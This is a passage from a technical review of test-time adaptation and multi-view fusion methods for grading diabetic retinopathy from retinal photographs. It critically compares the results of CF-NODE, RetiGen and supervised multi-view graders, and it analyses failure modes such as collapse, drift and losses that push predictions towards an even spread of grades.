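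A developer should test averaging on held-out source images first, because these results may not hold for a 320-pixel fundus photograph and a model trained on flipped images. The developer should also check the referral threshold, since averaging can change which photographs exceed it. For example, if the original photograph has a referral probability of 0.45 and four altered copies have probabilities of 0.38, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.34, the original is above a threshold of 0.40, but the average of all five (0.39) is below it.

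### How CF-NODE works

CF-NODE combines averaging with two other changes to the probabilities. Sabarish and Parashar (2026), in *CF-NODE*, designed it to grade each photograph independently with a frozen model, so it meets all three of the clinic's requirements. It has five steps:

1. The network divides the photograph into a 10 by 10 grid, with a feature vector for each region. CF-NODE ranks the 100 regions by a score $\phi_i=0.50a_i+0.25m_i+0.25c_i$. Here $a_i$ is the network's attention weight for the region, $m_i$ is the length of its feature vector, and $c_i$ is its similarity to all the regions.
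2. It weakens the highest-ranked regions at four levels. It multiplies the features of the top 2 regions by 0.75, the top 5 by 0.40, the top 10 by 0.20 and the top 15 by 0.10, starting from the original features each time.
3. It measures how far the expected grade, $\sum_k k\,p_k$, falls at each level. It then turns these falls into a temperature, a number that makes the probabilities more or less concentrated.
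4. It repeats the process for five copies (the original, two flips and two quarter-turns) and averages their probabilities.
5. It shifts the result towards the mix of grades in the full EyePACS training set.

Attention affects the ranking less than one would expect from its weight of 0.50. Attention weights sum to one across the regions, so an average region has an attention weight of 0.01, which adds only 0.005 to its score. The other two terms can each contribute as much as 0.25. The similarity term also favours regions that resemble the rest of the retina, so it is poorly suited to finding an isolated lesion. Sabarish and Parashar acknowledge that the ranking doesn't identify lesions, although they call the regions disease-related in their conclusion.

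If $\Delta_m$ is the fall in expected grade at level $m$, counting any rise as zero, the temperature is

$$\delta=\frac{\text{mean}(\Delta_m)}{\text{SD}(\Delta_m)+0.15},\qquad T=1.05-0.22\,\delta$$

with limits of 0.72 and 1.08. The new probability of each grade is proportional to $p_k^{1/T}$. Take the eye from the earlier examples, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.28, 0.12 and 0.05 for grades 0 to 4. Its expected grade is 1.37. If the four levels lower this by 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, then $\delta$ is 0.72 and $T$ is 0.89. The probabilities become 0.31, 0.25, 0.29, 0.11 and 0.04.

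Grade 0 is still the most likely, because changing the temperature never changes the order of the grades within a single copy. The temperature can affect the final grade only through the later steps, because a copy with more concentrated probabilities has more influence on the average, and the class mix is less likely to change its top grade. It can also change the AUC, because the AUC compares probabilities between patients, and each patient has their own temperature.

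The class mix can change the top grade directly. CF-NODE multiplies each grade's probability by that grade's share of EyePACS raised to the power 0.18, then rescales the results to add up to one. EyePACS is 73% grade 0, so this raises the probability of grade 0 by a factor of 1.33 relative to grade 2 and 1.91 relative to grade 4. This step alone lowers the example eye's original probability of referable disease from 0.45 to 0.39, so a clinic using a threshold of 0.40 would no longer refer the patient. Unlike the prevalence correction described earlier, this step uses the source's class mix rather than an estimate for the new site.

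### Where CF-NODE's gain comes from

Sabarish and Parashar trained a ResNet-50 on a balanced subset of 2,832 EyePACS images and used another 708 to choose settings. They tested it on five other datasets, with five training runs. All methods used the same source models, and no target labels influenced the settings. As in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, TENT, EATA and SAR updated only the classifier. The table gives averages over the five targets.

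| Method | AUC | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.782 | 0.359 |
| TENT | 0.782 | 0.387 |
| EATA | 0.781 | 0.374 |
| SAR | 0.776 | 0.375 |
| T3A | 0.791 | 0.361 |
| Five copies and class mix only | 0.797 | 0.407 |
| The same, weakening random regions | 0.798 | 0.407 |
| Full CF-NODE | 0.803 | 0.421 |

The full method gained 2.1 percentage points of AUC and 6.2 of macro F1 over the frozen model. Averaging the copies and applying the class mix, without weakening any regions, gained 1.5 and 4.8 points, which is about 70% of the full AUC gain and nearly 80% of the full macro F1 gain. These two simple steps also beat every competing method in the table.

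Weakening the ranked regions added 0.6 points to AUC and 1.4 to macro F1. Weakening random regions added almost nothing, so the ranking seems to have some value. But Sabarish and Parashar go too far in concluding that the gains come from the ranking, because their significance tests compare CF-NODE with the second-best method, not with the version that leaves out the weakening step.

The benefit also varied between targets:

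| Target | Macro F1, frozen | Copies and class mix | Full CF-NODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDRiD | 0.400 | 0.461 | 0.481 |
| Messidor-2 | 0.341 | 0.442 | 0.468 |
| DDR | 0.289 | 0.380 | 0.389 |
| DeepDRiD | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.396 |
| SUSTech-SYSU | 0.384 | 0.374 | 0.374 |

On SUSTech-SYSU, a Chinese dataset, CF-NODE improved AUC but slightly lowered macro F1. T3A did much worse there, with a macro F1 of 0.287.

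The study does not separate the effect of averaging from that of the class mix. The class mix could explain much of the rise in macro F1, because a model trained on equal numbers of each grade tends to predict severe grades too often in a population with many healthy eyes. Averaging probably matters more for AUC. It may have helped here, despite Medeiros's results, because the images were larger and the model had trained on horizontal flips and mild rotations. The model had not trained on vertical flips or quarter-turns, though, so some of the five copies may have worsened the prediction.

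Comparing results from the single photograph, the copies alone, the class-mix adjustment alone, and both together would show how much each addition contributes. Adding both to TENT and T3A would make the comparison with those methods fairer. Sabarish and Parashar also do not report sensitivity for referable disease or calibration error, even though the class-mix adjustment is designed to lower the predicted probability of severe grades.

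## Using several unlabelled views of the same eye

CF-NODE averages a model's predictions over flipped and rotated copies of one photograph. A haemorrhage outside the camera's field is missing from every copy, so averaging cannot reveal it. A second photograph centred on another part of the retina may show it.

### What a second field adds

Luo and colleagues cite a 2019 systematic review that found a single 45-degree photograph through an undilated pupil is not good enough for screening, because it misses lesions outside its field. Their remedy is four photographs per eye, which they describe as covering almost all of the retina. But they also give a figure of 13% per photograph, so four overlapping photographs would cover less than 52%.

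A single grading model became more accurate when given more photographs of the same eyes in *Incomplete Multi-view Diabetic Retinopathy Grading via Self-Supervised Inter- and Intra-View Restoration* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its accuracy was 79.2% with one view, 81.8% with two, 82.5% with three and 84.1% with four.

Software can't supply the missing fields, because a generated view can't show a lesion that the camera never photographed. Li and colleagues, who developed a multi-view grader called MVGFDR, used diffusion models to generate three extra views for each photograph in DDR. They trained a separate generator for each grade and picked the generator by the eye's true grade, so a classifier could learn the grade from small differences between generators. MVGFDR's 84.9% accuracy on these images is therefore weak evidence of how well it would grade real ones.

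Many clinics photograph two or more fields of each eye, but developers mostly train models on collections with one photograph per eye, such as EyePACS and Messidor. A hospital may therefore have three photographs of each eye that its model was never designed to combine. In *RetiGen*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to use these photographs without local labels.

### How MFIDDR got its labels

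Chen and colleagues tested RetiGen on MFIDDR, the dataset with four views of each eye. All the photographs in MFIDDR come from one camera model, and Luo and colleagues don't say how its seven graders settled disagreements.

The graders judged the four views together, so each photograph is given the grade of the whole eye. If the only haemorrhages are above the optic disc, the macula photograph may look healthy, and a model that gives it grade 0 is marked wrong even though that grade is correct for the photograph alone. MFIDDR also differs in grading practice from single-view datasets such as APTOS, whose graders saw less of the retina. Graders who see more of the retina will find at least as much disease, and usually more.

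Luo and colleagues don't list how many eyes of each grade are in the standard test set, but the sensitivities they report fit only one set of counts: 1,334 eyes of grade 0, 447 of grade 1, 183 of grade 2, 148 of grade 3 and 39 of grade 4. This mix matters for judging the results because a model that gave every eye grade 0 would be right 62.0% of the time.

### How RetiGen works

RetiGen starts from a source model that grades one photograph at a time. The model first gives every target photograph a pseudo-label. To try to even out the grades, RetiGen counts the photographs in the smallest grade, $N_m$, and keeps a random $N_m$ photographs from each of the five grades. If the smallest were grade 4, with 150 of 8,604 photographs, RetiGen would keep 750 and drop the other 91%. If the model never predicted grade 4, RetiGen would keep none. This step balances only the pseudo-labels, because the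 true grades are unknown.

The second step, self-distillation, trains the network on its own refined predictions. As in AdaContrast, a pseudo-label $\hat y$ from a lightly altered copy of each photograph serves as the target for the network's prediction $p$ on a heavily altered one:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=0}^{4}\hat y_i^{\,c}\log p_i^{\,c}+\sum_{c=0}^{4}\bar p^{\,c}\log\bar p^{\,c}$$

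The first term rewards agreement with the pseudo-label. In the second, $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the photographs, and the term is lowest when that average gives all five grades equal probability. This term stops the network from putting every eye in one grade, but it also pushes the network towards an even mix of grades, which few clinics have.

The pseudo-labels come from a slower copy of the network, the momentum model, whose parameters $\theta'$ trail those of the trained network, $\theta$:

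$$\theta'\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta'+0.001\,\theta$$

If the trained network moved to new parameters and stayed there, the momentum model would need 693 updates to get halfway. This keeps its features comparable over time, which matters because RetiGen stores them in a memory queue with the matching probabilities. (The text says that the queue holds lightly altered photographs, but the formula uses heavily altered ones, so anyone implementing the method should check the code.)

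The third step, neighbour voting, supplies the pseudo-labels much as in AdaContrast. RetiGen averages the momentum model's probabilities, $p'$, for the stored photographs with the most similar features. The grade with the highest probability in this average, $\hat p$, becomes the pseudo-label.

Finally, RetiGen averages the predictions for the $M$ views of the same eye, $\mathcal V_i$:

$$\mathring p_i^{\,c}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\in\mathcal V_i}p_j'^{\,c}$$

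The full method works offline because balancing the grades requires the whole collection in advance. Chen and colleagues also describe an online version for patients who arrive one by one. It keeps only neighbour voting and view averaging, so it involves no training.

As printed, the last formula averages the momentum model's own probabilities, $p'$, not the neighbours' votes, $\hat p$. The online version does no training, so its momentum model is identical to the source model, and the formula would simply average the frozen model's probabilities over four photographs. Chen and colleagues say the views are refined before averaging, so the votes probably do enter the final prediction, but the published equations don't show how.

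### The 2024 results

Chen and colleagues trained seven ResNet-50 source models on five combined datasets: DeepDRiD, IDRiD, APTOS, RLDR and DRTiD, which has two fields per eye. Their training methods include plain training, MixStyle, GDRNet, Fishr (which matches the variance of gradients across source datasets) and Mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels). The other two models, GREEN and CABNet, are networks designed for retinopathy grading. Each cell below gives the scores of the frozen model, online RetiGen and offline RetiGen, in that order.

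| Source model | AUC | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.755 / 0.807 / 0.815 | 53.5 / 61.7 / 54.5 | 0.394 / 0.420 / 0.455 |
| MixStyle | 0.691 / 0.736 / 0.732 | 33.0 / 33.5 / 50.3 | 0.242 / 0.238 / 0.361 |
| Fishr | 0.780 / 0.825 / 0.782 | 60.3 / 66.7 / 55.6 | 0.412 / 0.448 / 0.428 |
| GREEN | 0.788 / 0.821 / 0.825 | 63.8 / 65.1 / 49.9 | 0.417 / 0.463 / 0.473 |
| Mixup | 0.794 / 0.821 / 0.858 | 60.5 / 65.1 / 61.6 | 0.445 / 0.463 / 0.533 |
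| CABNet | 0.777 / 0.821 / 0.863 | 56.2 / 66.8 / 60.9 | 0.434 / 0.408 / 0.546 |
| GDRNet | 0.830 / 0.865 / 0.874 | 51.8 / 58.8 / 61.5 | 0.504 / 0.560 / 0.588 |
| Mean | 0.774 / 0.814 / 0.821 | 54.2 / 59.7 / 56.3 | 0.407 / 0.429 / 0.483 |

RetiGen raised AUC in every case, and the best result came from GDRNet with offline RetiGen. But offline, accuracy fell by 13.9 percentage points with GREEN and 4.7 with Fishr. Online, macro F1 fell slightly with MixStyle and by 0.026 with CABNet. These results, from Chen and colleagues' own table, contradict their conclusion that RetiGen improves any source method on all measures.

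On average, the online version achieved about five-sixths of the offline gain in AUC, and it was more accurate than the offline version with five of the seven source models. Training mostly raised macro F1. That is what one would expect if balancing the grades made the network predict rare grades more often in a population that is mostly healthy. None of the offline accuracies reaches 62.0%, the score for calling every eye healthy in the standard test set. (Chen and colleagues don't say whether they used that test set or the whole of MFIDDR.)

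An experiment with GDRNet had similar results. Self-distillation alone raised AUC from 0.830 to 0.838, neighbour voting and view averaging together raised it to 0.865, and all three combined raised it to 0.874.

The online figures need some care because GREEN and Mixup have exactly the same AUC, accuracy and macro F1 after adaptation, despite starting from different scores. One set is probably a copying error. A peer-reviewed version of *RetiGen* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has since appeared in *Computers in Biology and Medicine*, and any scores cited should come from that version.

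### The missing baseline

RetiGen receives four photographs of each eye. The preprint doesn't specify whether the frozen model was scored on single photographs or on all four. If it was scored on single photographs, RetiGen had three more pictures of each retina as well as a new method, and the extra pictures alone may explain most of the gain. Comparing RetiGen with a baseline that averages the frozen model's predictions over the same four views would settle this.

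A rough calculation shows how easily averaging could account for the online result. Suppose the task is a yes-or-no one, the scores of healthy and diseased eyes follow normal distributions with equal spread, and all four views are equally informative. If the errors of any two views have correlation $\rho$, averaging changes the AUC as follows:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_4)=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)}{\sqrt{(1+3\rho)/4}}$$

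Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.830 stays the same if the errors are perfectly correlated and rises to 0.97 if they are independent. A correlation of 0.66 gives 0.865, which is the online score with GDRNet. A correlation that high is plausible for photographs of the same eye taken minutes apart with the same camera.

Extra views also helped in supervised work on MFIDDR. Li and colleagues trained RETFound on single views and on all four together. The AUC rose from 0.861 with the best single view to 0.890 with all four, a gain of 0.029. Online RetiGen gained 0.035 with GDRNet. The two experiments aren't closely comparable because Li and colleagues had local labels, but their result shows that extra views can produce a gain of about this size without adaptation to a new site.

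Neighbour voting may still help, but its effect is hard to separate from that of view averaging, because the photographs most similar to a view may include other views of the same eye. If the features group photographs by field, though, a disc photograph's neighbours will mostly be disc photographs from other patients. Chen and colleagues didn't test neighbour voting, view averaging or the balancing step separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

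The comparison with other adaptation methods has the same weakness.

| Method | AUC, plain training | Macro F1, plain training | AUC, GDRNet | Macro F1, GDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.755 | 0.394 | 0.830 | 0.504 |
| TENT | 0.668 | 0.284 | 0.737 | 0.362 |
| AdaContrast | 0.695 | 0.313 | 0.778 | 0.424 |
| RetiGen, offline | 0.815 | 0.455 | 0.874 | 0.588 |

TENT and AdaContrast both did worse than no adaptation, which is a reason to be cautious about using them on retinal photographs. The comparison is weaker evidence for RetiGen, because the preprint doesn't say whether the other two methods also had their predictions averaged over four views. AdaContrast lowered GDRNet's AUC by 0.052, while RetiGen's self-distillation alone raised it by 0.008, even though both use nearly the same queue, neighbour vote and training on altered copies. The contrastive loss, the balancing step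 or the choice of learning rate could explain the difference.

The preprint's code, RViMLab's *RetiGen*, includes scripts to run T3A, TAST and another method on the same source models, but no results. A researcher with that code and MFIDDR could also run the missing baseline without collecting new data. They would test, in order, the frozen model on the macula view, the frozen model averaged over four views, the same with neighbour voting, and the full method, with one score per eye each time.

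Even a clean result on MFIDDR would cover only one new site. Chen and colleagues varied the source datasets but always used MFIDDR as the target, so their experiments can't show how well RetiGen would work with another camera, two views instead of four, or sicker patients.

### Rules for combining views

Huang, Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Multi-modal and Multi-view Fundus Image Fusion for Retinopathy Diagnosis*, distinguish three levels at which a model can combine images. It can join the pixels before they enter the network, join the features partway through, or make a separate decision for each image and combine the decisions. A hospital with a frozen single-view model can only combine decisions.

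Averaging the predictions for each view is the usual choice, but it can hide disease that only one photograph shows. Suppose a model gives the four views of an eye referable probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, because only the last one shows the haemorrhages. The average is 0.375, so a clinic with a threshold of 0.40 would not refer the patient. The table compares this hypothetical eye with one that has faint signs of disease in three views and a healthy one with a speck of dust on one photograph.

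| Rule | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.38, no referral | 0.45, referral | 0.19, no referral |
| Maximum | 0.90, referral | 0.50, referral | 0.45, referral |
| Mean of the two highest | 0.55, referral | 0.50, referral | 0.28, no referral |
| Majority of views at 0.40 or above | 1 of 4, no referral | 3 of 4, referral | 1 of 4, no referral |
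| Chance of disease in at least one view, if the views were independent | 0.95, referral | 0.91, referral | 0.60, referral |

Taking the maximum identifies the first eye but also refers the healthy one. If a model flags 5% of healthy photographs and its errors are independent, taking the maximum of four views flags 18.5% of healthy eyes. Errors are correlated in practice, so the true figure would be lower, but specificity still falls with each added photograph. The last rule has the same problem, but worse. A healthy eye with a probability of only 0.15 in each of the four views would score 0.48.

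Averaging the two highest probabilities classifies all three eyes correctly, but only because of the numbers chosen here. If the dust had produced a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.45, no rule could have distinguished the healthy eye from the first one, because the four probabilities don't show whether the model responded to blood or to dust, which a person could tell from the photograph.

Neighbour voting can make the averaging problem worse. Suppose the decisive photograph's neighbours have probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. If RetiGen replaces the photograph's own 0.9 with their mean of 0.5, the eye's average falls from 0.375 to 0.275. This kind of smoothing could explain CABNet's online result. Its accuracy rose by 10.6 points while its macro F1 fell, as would happen if averaging moved many healthy eyes and some severely diseased ones into grade 0.

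Each rule also needs its own threshold. A clinic that keeps a threshold of 0.40 when it switches from the score of one photograph to the highest score of four becomes much more likely to refer an eye. Single-view source data can't show where the new threshold should be, so the clinic needs some graded eyes with all their views.

No rule of this kind can properly apply the international criteria for grade 3, which depend on findings in several quadrants. The model would have to total the lesions across photographs without double-counting any in overlapping areas, so it would have to match locations on the retina between views.

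There is little published evidence on the simple rules, and one apparent source is misleading. Luo and colleagues list 14 standard networks first with the macula view and then as multi-view methods that average the results of four views. The multi-view figures can't be based on one decision per eye, because one network is reported to detect 19.23% of the 39 eyes with grade 4, which is seven and a half eyes. They are almost certainly the mean scores of four single-view networks. Accuracy changed by between −1.5 and 0.8 points from the macula view to the multi-view figures, and the average change was close to zero. This shows that the other fields were about as useful as the macula when graded alone, but not whether combining them helps.

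The same paper includes a better test, in which Luo and colleagues removed the fusion unit from their model, MVCINN, and added up the results for the four views. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 75.2%. The closest evidence on taking the maximum comes from MVCNN, an older design that keeps the largest value of each feature across the views. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 version graded 72.3% of eyes correctly with one view and 77.4% with four. But MVCNN is trained to use those maxima, so its result doesn't carry over to taking the maximum of a frozen model's final probabilities.

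### Graders trained on labelled sets of views

Models trained on complete, graded sets of views do much better on MFIDDR than RetiGen. Their task is easier because the standard training set includes 6,462 graded eyes photographed with the same camera as the test set.

| Model | MFIDDR labels used in training | Views | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDRNet, frozen | No | Not stated | 51.8% | 0.830 |
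| GDRNet with offline RetiGen | No | Four | 61.5% | 0.874 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Best single view | 73.2% | 0.868 |
| MVCINN (2023) | Yes | Four | 80.1% | 0.911 |
| Wu and colleagues' model (2026) | Yes | Four | 84.1% | – |
| MVGFDR (2026) | Yes | Four | 85.9% | 0.962 |

RetiGen used no local labels but ranked eyes about as well as a ResNet-50 trained on a single MFIDDR view, if the two papers calculated AUC in the same way. It was far less accurate at assigning the grade. Part of that gap may arise because different sets of graders draw the boundaries between grades differently, which only local labels can correct.

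The recent supervised models combine features rather than final probabilities. MVGFDR sorts each view's features into 32 groups, from coarse patterns, such as brightness and large vessels, to fine ones, such as lesion edges. Coarse patterns look much the same in every view, so the model combines only the eight finest groups from each. It uses the rest for a side task during training, reconstructing hidden parts of one view's coarse features from the other three views. Wu and colleagues' model instead compares every region of one view with every region of the others, so that it can relate two pictures of the same place. *Wavelet-based Global-Local Interaction Network with Cross-Attention for Multi-View Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes another such grader, which matched Wu and colleagues' 84.1% when also given lesion maps.

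High accuracy hides poor results for the eyes in most urgent need. Hu and colleagues' model had a precision of 87.5% and an F1 score of 0.298 for grade 4 in Wu and colleagues' tests, which means that it found only seven of the 39 eyes with proliferative disease. Wu and colleagues' own model found 19. MVGFDR detected about 55% of them, fewer than the 28 that a single-view network in the same study found, although half of that network's grade 4 predictions were wrong. (MVGFDR's sensitivities for the five grades imply an overall accuracy of 85.1%, slightly below the 85.9% in its main table.)

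Each of these scores comes from a model trained and tested on the same dataset. Li and colleagues also report 92.7% accuracy on DRTiD, but they trained a new model for it. It is unclear whether a supervised multi-view grader would keep its lead at a hospital with a different camera. Its performance could drop more than a single-view model's if it has learned exactly how MFIDDR's four fields overlap.

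### Missing and ungradable views

A multi-view model also has to work when a view is missing or unusable because the patient blinked, tired or had a pupil too small for the photograph. Wu and colleagues removed views of the eyes in the MFIDDR test set and measured the accuracy of several supervised grading models.

| Model | One view | Two views | Three views | Four views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVCINN | 68.7% | 75.7% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
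| CVSA, which aligns regions across views | 40.5% | 78.2% | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| Hu and colleagues' model, with lesion maps | 78.4% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Wu and colleagues' model | 79.2% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 84.1% |

With one photograph, CVSA did much worse than a model that labels every eye healthy, and MVCINN was less accurate than the best ordinary single-view network in its own paper, which reached 74.4%. A model built for four views can therefore be a poor choice for a clinic that often gets only one.

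Wu and colleagues trained their model to handle missing views by hiding up to three of the four views, along with a quarter of the patches in each photograph. A teacher network received all four complete views, and the main network learned to produce the same features from the parts that weren't hidden. At the clinic, the model makes one prediction from the combined features and one for each view, inferring the features of any missing view from the others. The weights of these five predictions add up to 5. When any view is missing, the combined prediction and every missing view's prediction each have a weight of 0.5, and the available views share the rest. If only one photograph is available, its prediction has a weight of 3, or 60% of the total, and the three missing views account for 30%, even though they contain no new evidence about the patient.

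The model's lead when given one photograph is hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues say the single-view networks they compare it with were trained on all four fields, but the scores are the same as those Luo and colleagues report for networks given only the macula view. If Luo and colleagues are right, the new model was trained on four times as many photographs as those networks.

Outside ophthalmology, *GIIM* (2026) compared ways of handling missing views in liver and breast imaging. Missing views lowered performance by about 4% in the liver data and 5% in the breast data. When views were missing at testing, a fixed placeholder often worked better than an artificial feature vector designed to resemble a real one. The researchers suggest that an obvious placeholder helps the model learn to rely on the available images. The same may be true of retinal models, but this would need to be tested.

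When a photograph is missing, the simplest approach for a frozen single-view model is to average the probabilities from the remaining photographs. Filling the gap with a black image is dangerous because the model will still return a probability for it. But leaving a photograph out isn't safe either. If an eye's four photographs would give probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, but the fourth is too blurred to use, the average will be 0.2 and the patient will appear to be at low risk.

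Staff should therefore retake a failed view while the patient is still there, and the clinic needs a rule for when that doesn't work. *HierarchiRetina* (2026) counts an ungradable image as a referral, consistent with the International Council of Ophthalmology's advice. Applying that rule to every view could overwhelm a clinic. If 10% of photographs were ungradable and the failures were independent, 34% of eyes would have at least one bad photograph out of four. Failures tend to cluster in the same eyes, particularly those with cataract, so the real share would be smaller. A service could instead choose essential fields, such as the macula and the disc, and refer a patient only when one of those has no gradable photograph or when the remaining views are suspicious.

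## Recognising when adaptation does harm

Adaptation has made some retinal models worse. On MFIDDR, for example, TENT and AdaContrast scored below the frozen model. Sabarish and Parashar let TENT, EATA and SAR change only the classifier because the methods' original update rules gave unstable and poorer results. They don't publish the scores from the original rules, so the size of the drop is unknown.

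Even the restricted versions did harm at one site, SUSTech-SYSU, where every method Sabarish and Parashar tested lowered macro F1. SAR lowered it from 0.384 to 0.348 but raised AUC from 0.800 to 0.822, so a team that checked only AUC would have thought SAR had helped. Averaging over the five sites also hides the harm, because every method raised mean macro F1.

### How adaptation goes wrong

| Failure | Mechanism | Visible sign | Safeguard |
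|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced errors | The model trains on its own confident mistakes | Confidence rises, and most changed decisions go in one direction | Limit the updates and have a person grade the disputed eyes |
| Collapse to one grade | Updates favour the grade that the model already predicts most | One grade takes a growing share of a fixed set of photographs | Reset to the source parameters |
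| Small or single-grade batches | A few eyes determine the statistics and the gradient | Grades change with the batch size | Pool many patients, or use a backbone with layer normalisation |
| Dependence on patient order | Each update affects everyone who comes later | Shuffling the same photographs changes their grades | Adapt offline on shuffled images, then freeze the model |
| Slow drift | Small errors add up over many updates | The gap from the original model widens, although each day's change is small | Compare with the original model and reset on a schedule |
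| Lost calibration | Training raises confidence in right and wrong grades alike | Probabilities pile up near 0 and 1 | Recalibrate on graded local photographs |
| Settings tuned on target labels | Developers keep whatever suits the test set | The gain disappears at the next site | Fix the settings before using any target labels |

Collapse can start from a small imbalance in a model's predictions. *DELTA* (2023) examined a model on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images with 100 test images in each class. Even without distribution shift, the most predicted class received 46 more predictions than the least predicted one. Test-time updates then favoured the dominant classes.

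A clinic can't detect collapse by counting grades alone. If a model calls 95% of this week's eyes healthy, it may have collapsed, or the patients may have been healthier. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes this ambiguity. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) avoids it by periodically reclassifying a stored bank of examples and measuring the largest share assigned to a single class. If the bank's contents stay the same, a rise in that share must come from a change in the model. A retinal service could store 20 photographs of each of the five grades, so that the largest share would be 20% for a perfect model.

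Small batches are often unrepresentative. With the EyePACS mix of grades, four randomly chosen eyes have a 29% chance of all being grade 0, and a batch of 32 has a 52% chance of containing no proliferative disease. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), which introduced SAR, found in experiments on everyday images that a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation deteriorated severely when batches had fewer than eight images. Networks with layer or group normalisation were more stable. Screening clinics often meet none of the three conditions that, according to *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), earlier methods may need: one kind of shift at a time, whole batches of images, and equally common classes throughout.

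A team can check the effect of patient order without labels by running the adaptation on the same month of photographs in several orders, including the real one, and counting the patients whose referral decision changes. *TTN* (2023) explains that order matters because an error from one batch carries over to later ones, so performance can collapse quickly after one strongly wrong signal.

Drift takes longer to appear. Many methods rely on a slowly updated teacher, like RetiGen's momentum model. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that such a teacher only postpones collapse, whereas a teacher with fixed weights prevented it and still let the adapted model outperform the teacher. The failures appeared on very long sequences. APTOS has only enough photographs for 115 batches of 32, so a good result on it is weak evidence of how a model will behave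 after a year of updates.

### A term that makes healthy eyes look diseased

Some methods try to prevent collapse by rewarding an even spread of grades. SHOT, a source-free adaptation method, does this, and so does RetiGen's self-distillation. In SHOT, the loss for a batch of $B$ eyes combines the entropy of each prediction with the entropy of their average, $\bar p$:

$$L=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i)-H(\bar p)$$

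The first part is the entropy that TENT minimises, and the second rewards the even spread. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) calls the second part a mild and well-motivated safeguard when each image belongs to exactly one class. That may be true of benchmarks with equally common classes, but some retinal grades are far more common than others.

In EyePACS, grades 0 to 4 make up about 73.5%, 7.0%, 15.1%, 2.5% and 2.0% of the images. Suppose a model grades a batch with this mix perfectly and with complete confidence. Every individual entropy is zero, and the average prediction equals the true mix, so the loss is

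$$L=0-H(0.735,\,0.070,\,0.151,\,0.025,\,0.020)=-0.87$$

The minimum is $-\log 5=-1.61$, which the model reaches only if it confidently assigns a fifth of the eyes to each grade. In a batch of 1,000 eyes, it would have to move at least 535 healthy ones out of grade 0, about 404 of them to grade 2 or above. Specificity for referable disease would fall from 100% to about 50%. A more even mix of grades reduces the damage, but even in DDR, where Su and colleagues put the share of grade 0 at 45.8%, at least a quarter of the images would still need a wrong grade.

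Training may stop well short of this minimum. A completely confident prediction has no gradient, so the healthy eyes that move first are those the model is less sure about. If we leave out the division by batch size, one step of size 1 changes the score for grade $k$ by

$$\Delta a_k=p_k\left[\log\frac{p_k}{\bar p_k}-\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{\bar p_j}\right]$$

The step compares the eye's probability for each grade with the batch average, so it tends to raise grades that are rare in the batch. Take a healthy eye with probabilities of 0.60, 0.05, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05, in a batch whose average prediction matches the EyePACS mix:

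| After one step | Probability of grade 0 | Probability of referable disease |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Entropy alone | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Entropy and even spread | 0.54 | 0.41 |

At a threshold of 0.40, the term for even spread has caused a healthy patient to be referred. It can also help a patient whose severe disease the model underestimated, so sensitivity may rise as specificity falls.

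A model with a single yes-or-no output has the same problem. If 10% of patients have referable disease, a batch of correct, confident predictions has a loss of −0.33, but the loss reaches its minimum of −0.69 only if the model flags half of the patients.

### When balancing by pseudo-label helps

To avoid this conflict, RetiGen selects equal numbers of photographs from each predicted grade before training. If the pseudo-labels are right, each grade makes up one-fifth of the selected photographs. A perfect model then reaches the term's minimum of −1.61, so the term no longer pushes predictions for healthy eyes towards disease.

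Balancing the training set by pseudo-label can fail when the pseudo-labels for rare grades are wrong. Suppose a site has 10,000 photographs with the EyePACS mix of grades, and the model correctly identifies 60% of the 202 with grade 4 but assigns grade 4 to 2% of the 7,348 healthy ones. Its grade 4 group then has 121 correctly labelled photographs and 147 healthy ones. If this is the smallest group, the balanced set has 268 photographs per grade, or 1,340 in all. The 147 mislabelled healthy photographs make up 11% of this set, up from 1.5% of the original collection.

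*Class Overwhelms* (2023) warns that balancing classes by target pseudo-labels can introduce errors and bias because the early labels are inaccurate. Keeping only confident labels may not help, since it can remove some classes. Balancing also needs enough images to include every grade. *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) tested DOT, which reweights predicted classes as images arrive, and found that its performance dropped sharply with very small batches or extreme class imbalance.

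Even after accurate balancing, the model's probabilities need the prevalence correction described earlier. A more direct remedy is to replace the even spread with an estimate of the site's real mix, $\pi$:

$$L=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i)+D_{KL}(\bar p\,\Vert\,\pi)$$

When a batch has that mix, correct and confident predictions now give a loss of zero, the minimum. But overestimating the share of severe disease in $\pi$ would recreate the original problem. Small batches also rarely match the site's overall mix, so the average should cover many patients.

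### Twenty methods for medical segmentation

*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the widest medical comparison of adaptation methods, but it covers segmentation rather than grading. It tests twenty methods on seven kinds of image, all with a U-Net, a standard segmentation network. Each test uses one source and one target. The table counts the methods whose Dice score (overlap with the true outline) was lower than the frozen model's.

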